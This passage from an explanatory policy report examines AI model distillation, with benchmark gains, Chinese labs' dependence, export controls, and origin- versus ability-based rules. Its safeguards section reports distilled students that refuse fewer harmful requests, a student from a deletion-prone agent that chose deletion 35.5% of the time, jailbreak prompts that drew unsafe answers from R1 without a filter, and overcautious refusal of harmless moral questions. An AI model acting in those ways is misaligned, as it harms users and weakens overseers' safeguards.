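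| Test (% correct) | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the first model and R1 in competition maths, but only 43% in science. DeepSeek's smallest student model, with 1.5 billion weights, was even more uneven. It scored 28.9% on the AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

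Two years earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reached a much more discouraging conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the student models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the students did no better than their base models on tests of knowledge and coding. The students had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters missed their factual errors. But a student trained on about 6,000 examples of one type of factual question came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that type.

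These results are compatible. R1's samples included its reasoning, and DeepSeek mostly tested reasoning. DeepSeek also started with stronger base models, which Gudibande and colleagues had said would help more than extra imitation data.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly uneven results from training a model with 3 billion weights on the output of commercial frontier models, which show only summaries of their reasoning. The trained model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, it reached only 12% to 16%. Some of the GSM8K gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer, since a score under 1% is very low even for a small model.

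Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also learn from a teacher. *ActionOPD* (2026) reports that distillation raised students' average scores on four benchmarks by 3.3 to 6.9 points, with gains on benchmarks left out of training. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a student trained on just 37 of its teacher's attempts solved about 10 of 44 unfamiliar tasks, while the teacher solved 20.

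Distillation can also make a model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared student models' performance before and after distillation, which earlier studies of the question had not done. In most of its experiments, training on a teacher's reasoning made the student worse at maths. The students had already been trained extensively, and the teacher's examples seem to have disrupted what they knew.

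*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as transferring capabilities "with minimal performance loss". That fits the best results on a chosen skill, but not typical results. Most of the student models tested were small, though, and a large laboratory with a strong base model could probably keep more of the teacher model T's capabilities.

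A distilled model can even surpass its teacher, because its developer can keep training it. Lebovic (2026) gives the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an example in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, and disputes Kratsios's statement that distilled models fall short of the original. But the more a developer trains a model after distillation, the smaller the share of its capabilities that comes from the teacher.

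### How much do Chinese laboratories depend on it?

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, assumed that each exchange Anthropic reported in February contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. By this rough estimate, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since one stage of Olmo 3's training used about 20 billion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected their effect to be negligible.

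Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek did not depend much on distillation, since it made less than 1% of the reported queries yet was among China's strongest developers.

This argument has weakened since Lambert made it in July. Anthropic's September report attributed more than 12 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, and both reports cover only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected. A small number of exchanges can also matter if the developer chooses them well. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to produce its R1 students, and in a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert puts a typical dataset for this stage of training at about a million prompts.

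In the same post, Lambert makes a better argument that dependence on distillation is limited. A teacher's answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new area. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the developer filters the data and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. As laboratories spend more on that stage, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final performance. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, also describes frontier data as a very good start but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

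US officials disagree. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation has significantly shortened development times and cut costs for the companies they accuse. They cite the scale of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the core of those companies' strategy. But a large campaign shows only that a company put in a lot of effort, which may not have worked. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found the same disagreement. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including engineering and algorithms.

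SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot settle the question. On an index combining more than 50 benchmarks, it estimates that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points that November. The agencies date the earliest campaigns they describe to late 2024, so most of the catching up came before or around the time those campaigns began. This counts slightly against distillation as the main cause, although nobody knows how much distillation went undetected before then.

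### Do the safeguards survive?

Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help develop biological weapons. Most controlled studies support the general point that a student model can learn a skill without the accompanying safeguards.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

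*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tested three models on 50 harmful prompts. The student gave unsafe answers to 43, more than its teacher (33) or its base model (23). The teacher was evidently not very safe, so the study is poor evidence of what happens to strong safeguards.

Other results are more mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models picked up ChatGPT's cautious style. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled models leaked less private information than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, but refused 32% of harmless moral questions, up from under 1%. Much probably depends on which answers the developer collects. If D's developer asks T only for code, D's training data will contain few refusals.

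Unsafe behaviors can also pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models distilled from an agent that tended to delete things chose deletion 35.5% of the time in one experiment, compared with 1.2% without that training.

Some safeguards can't pass to a student, because they are not in the teacher's weights. Companies often run separate filters that check a model's answers before the user sees them. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreak prompts, the model gave unsafe answers to 86% of them without such a filter and 4% with one. D's developer would have to build its own filter, and anyone who downloaded D could run it without one.

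Even a student that inherited all of T's refusals might soon lose them. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further fine-tuning can undo the protections in a public model. It can also undo F's protections if F's developer publishes the weights. The concern about safeguards is therefore largely about open weights, whether or not the developer used distillation.

### What would control achieve?

The main argument for controlling copies is that distillation undercuts US restrictions on chip exports, because it lets a Chinese developer benefit from computing that an American company paid for. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation as one of three ways around the restrictions, along with industrial espionage and obtaining computing power by other means, such as smuggling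 chips. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. If so, chip controls already limit it to some extent.

Just Security argues for government action to keep frontier capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that copying could weaken the incentive to invest in frontier models.

Controlling copies might matter most if American companies decided to slow down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should ask how large the gap would be in that case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up rather than overtake. During a slowdown, the American companies would want to prevent rivals from catching up. Hansen wants a wider gap to give these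 companies time for more thorough safety tests, though she concedes that it may be impossible to stop distillation entirely.

Any delay would probably be shorter than the time each distiller loses, because the public gets a capability from whichever developer releases it first. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Suppose three developers are working on open models that will match one of T's skills, and that only two of them distil:

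| Developer | Release if distillation continues | Release if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| First distiller | Month 4 | Month 9 |
| Second distiller | Month 5 | Month 12 |
| Independent developer | Month 7 | Month 7 |

Controlling copies would delay the distillers by five and seven months, but the public would wait only three months longer for the skill. From month 7, the distillers could build on the independent developer's weights, which might shorten their delays.

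Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most and large technology companies least, since the large companies have plenty of their own data. Kevin Xu, an investor cited in Interconnects, suggests that a ban could even backfire, because laboratories that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, and cutting them off would force them to learn those techniques.

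Broad rules would also affect developers whom nobody accuses of fraud. Lambert notes that Nvidia's Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed ones. He worries that new rules could make Chinese open models too risky to use, and thinks it would take at least six months to build American replacements that people adopt. Academics and small companies would suffer most. Sokhansanj objects that new rights over outputs would favour the few companies that already have the most computing power and user data. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a reason to act against Chinese companies.

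These drawbacks are a good reason to avoid broad rules, but they hardly apply to stopping false accounts, which both Lambert and Sokhansanj support. The two sides disagree more about whether restricting distillation can work. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because they think it can be fixed. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to restrict completely and expects limits on chips to achieve far more.

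### Following a skill from T to the public

Suppose T is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. D's developer collects T's answers, trains D on them and publishes D's weights. Other companies then fine-tune D, or train their own models on its answers.

The later steps are already common. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for an early stage of training its model Inkling. The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. If they are right, Inkling may have learned something that came from an OpenAI model, without Thinking Machines breaking OpenAI's terms.

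The owner and the government have fewer options at each step:

| Tool | While T is answering | While only D's developer has D | After D's weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Can block the queries | Cannot take back the answers | Can only protect newer versions of T |
| Contract | Binds the account holder | Allows a claim for damages | Does not bind people who download D |
| Copyright | Covers few of T's answers | Weak against D | Weak against D and models based on it |
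| Fingerprints and watermarks | Can mark the answers | Can show that D learned from them | Can still identify D, but cannot remove it |
| Sanctions | Can deter distillers and resellers | Can restrict the developer's access to US technology | Can discourage businesses from using D, but cannot delete it |

Access controls are the only tool on the list that can keep the skill from leaving T, and they work better when they restrict accounts than when they alter answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine ways of altering or limiting a teacher's output, each on three benchmarks. Removing the teacher's written reasoning cut the student's maths score to 46% of what it would otherwise have been, but this was the only substantial effect among the 27 results. The other defences reduced scores by at most 7%, and a few students did slightly better. This casts doubt on the US agencies' advice to alter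 the answers that suspected distillers receive, although the experiments covered only one pair of models from the same family.

Some of T's answers will spread in ways that the owner can't stop by blocking accounts. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately train its V3 base model on answers from OpenAI's models, but that some web pages it collected contained a significant number of them.

A public release makes D easier to test for a watermark, since anyone with T's key can examine the weights, but the result is less useful because people may already have thousands of copies. Lineage tests would still not link D or its fine-tuned versions to T, and T's watermark would probably weaken with each round of training.

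The law could limit the spread of stolen weights more than the spread of distilled skills. If courts decided that copyright protects weights, the original model's owner could demand that websites remove the stolen model and any fine-tuned version of it. Trade secret law would help less once the weights were public, because they would no longer be secret. Neither law would remove the copies on people's own computers.

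### Should the rule depend on origin or ability?

Suppose D and F are equally good at finding security flaws, and both developers plan to publish their weights. A rule against copies would restrict D but not F, so anyone who wanted to attack a hospital's network could still download F. The same rule could also restrict a harmless student model, such as the small one that turns PDFs into clean text.

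A rule based on what a model can do gives different results:

| Model | Rule based on origin | Rule based on ability |
|---|---|---|
| D, with a dangerous skill | Restricted | Restricted |
| D, without one | Restricted | Allowed |
| F, with a dangerous skill | Allowed | Restricted |
| F, without one | Allowed | Allowed |

The second rule fits the safety concern better and doesn't require anyone to prove where a model came from. But it would not compensate T's owner if D's developer had lied to get the answers, and it would impose tests and delays on F's developer, who has done nothing wrong. Small open projects might struggle to pay for the tests.

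Ability is also hard to measure. A model may fail a test and then pass it after someone fine-tunes it or finds a better prompt, so regulators would have to test each model both before and after a moderate effort to improve its results. They would also have to set a limit on ability, and raise it as similar models became freely available.

Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open models already provide the same help. The last question matters most in choosing between the rules. If F is already public, keeping D private achieves little. If nothing like D exists yet, stopping the queries could delay the skill's release. Testing D before publication could prevent the release for as long as no other developer releases a similar model.

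Both kinds of rule have to take effect before the weights are public, and both depend on cooperation between countries. A government that restricts F at home can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a model just like it.
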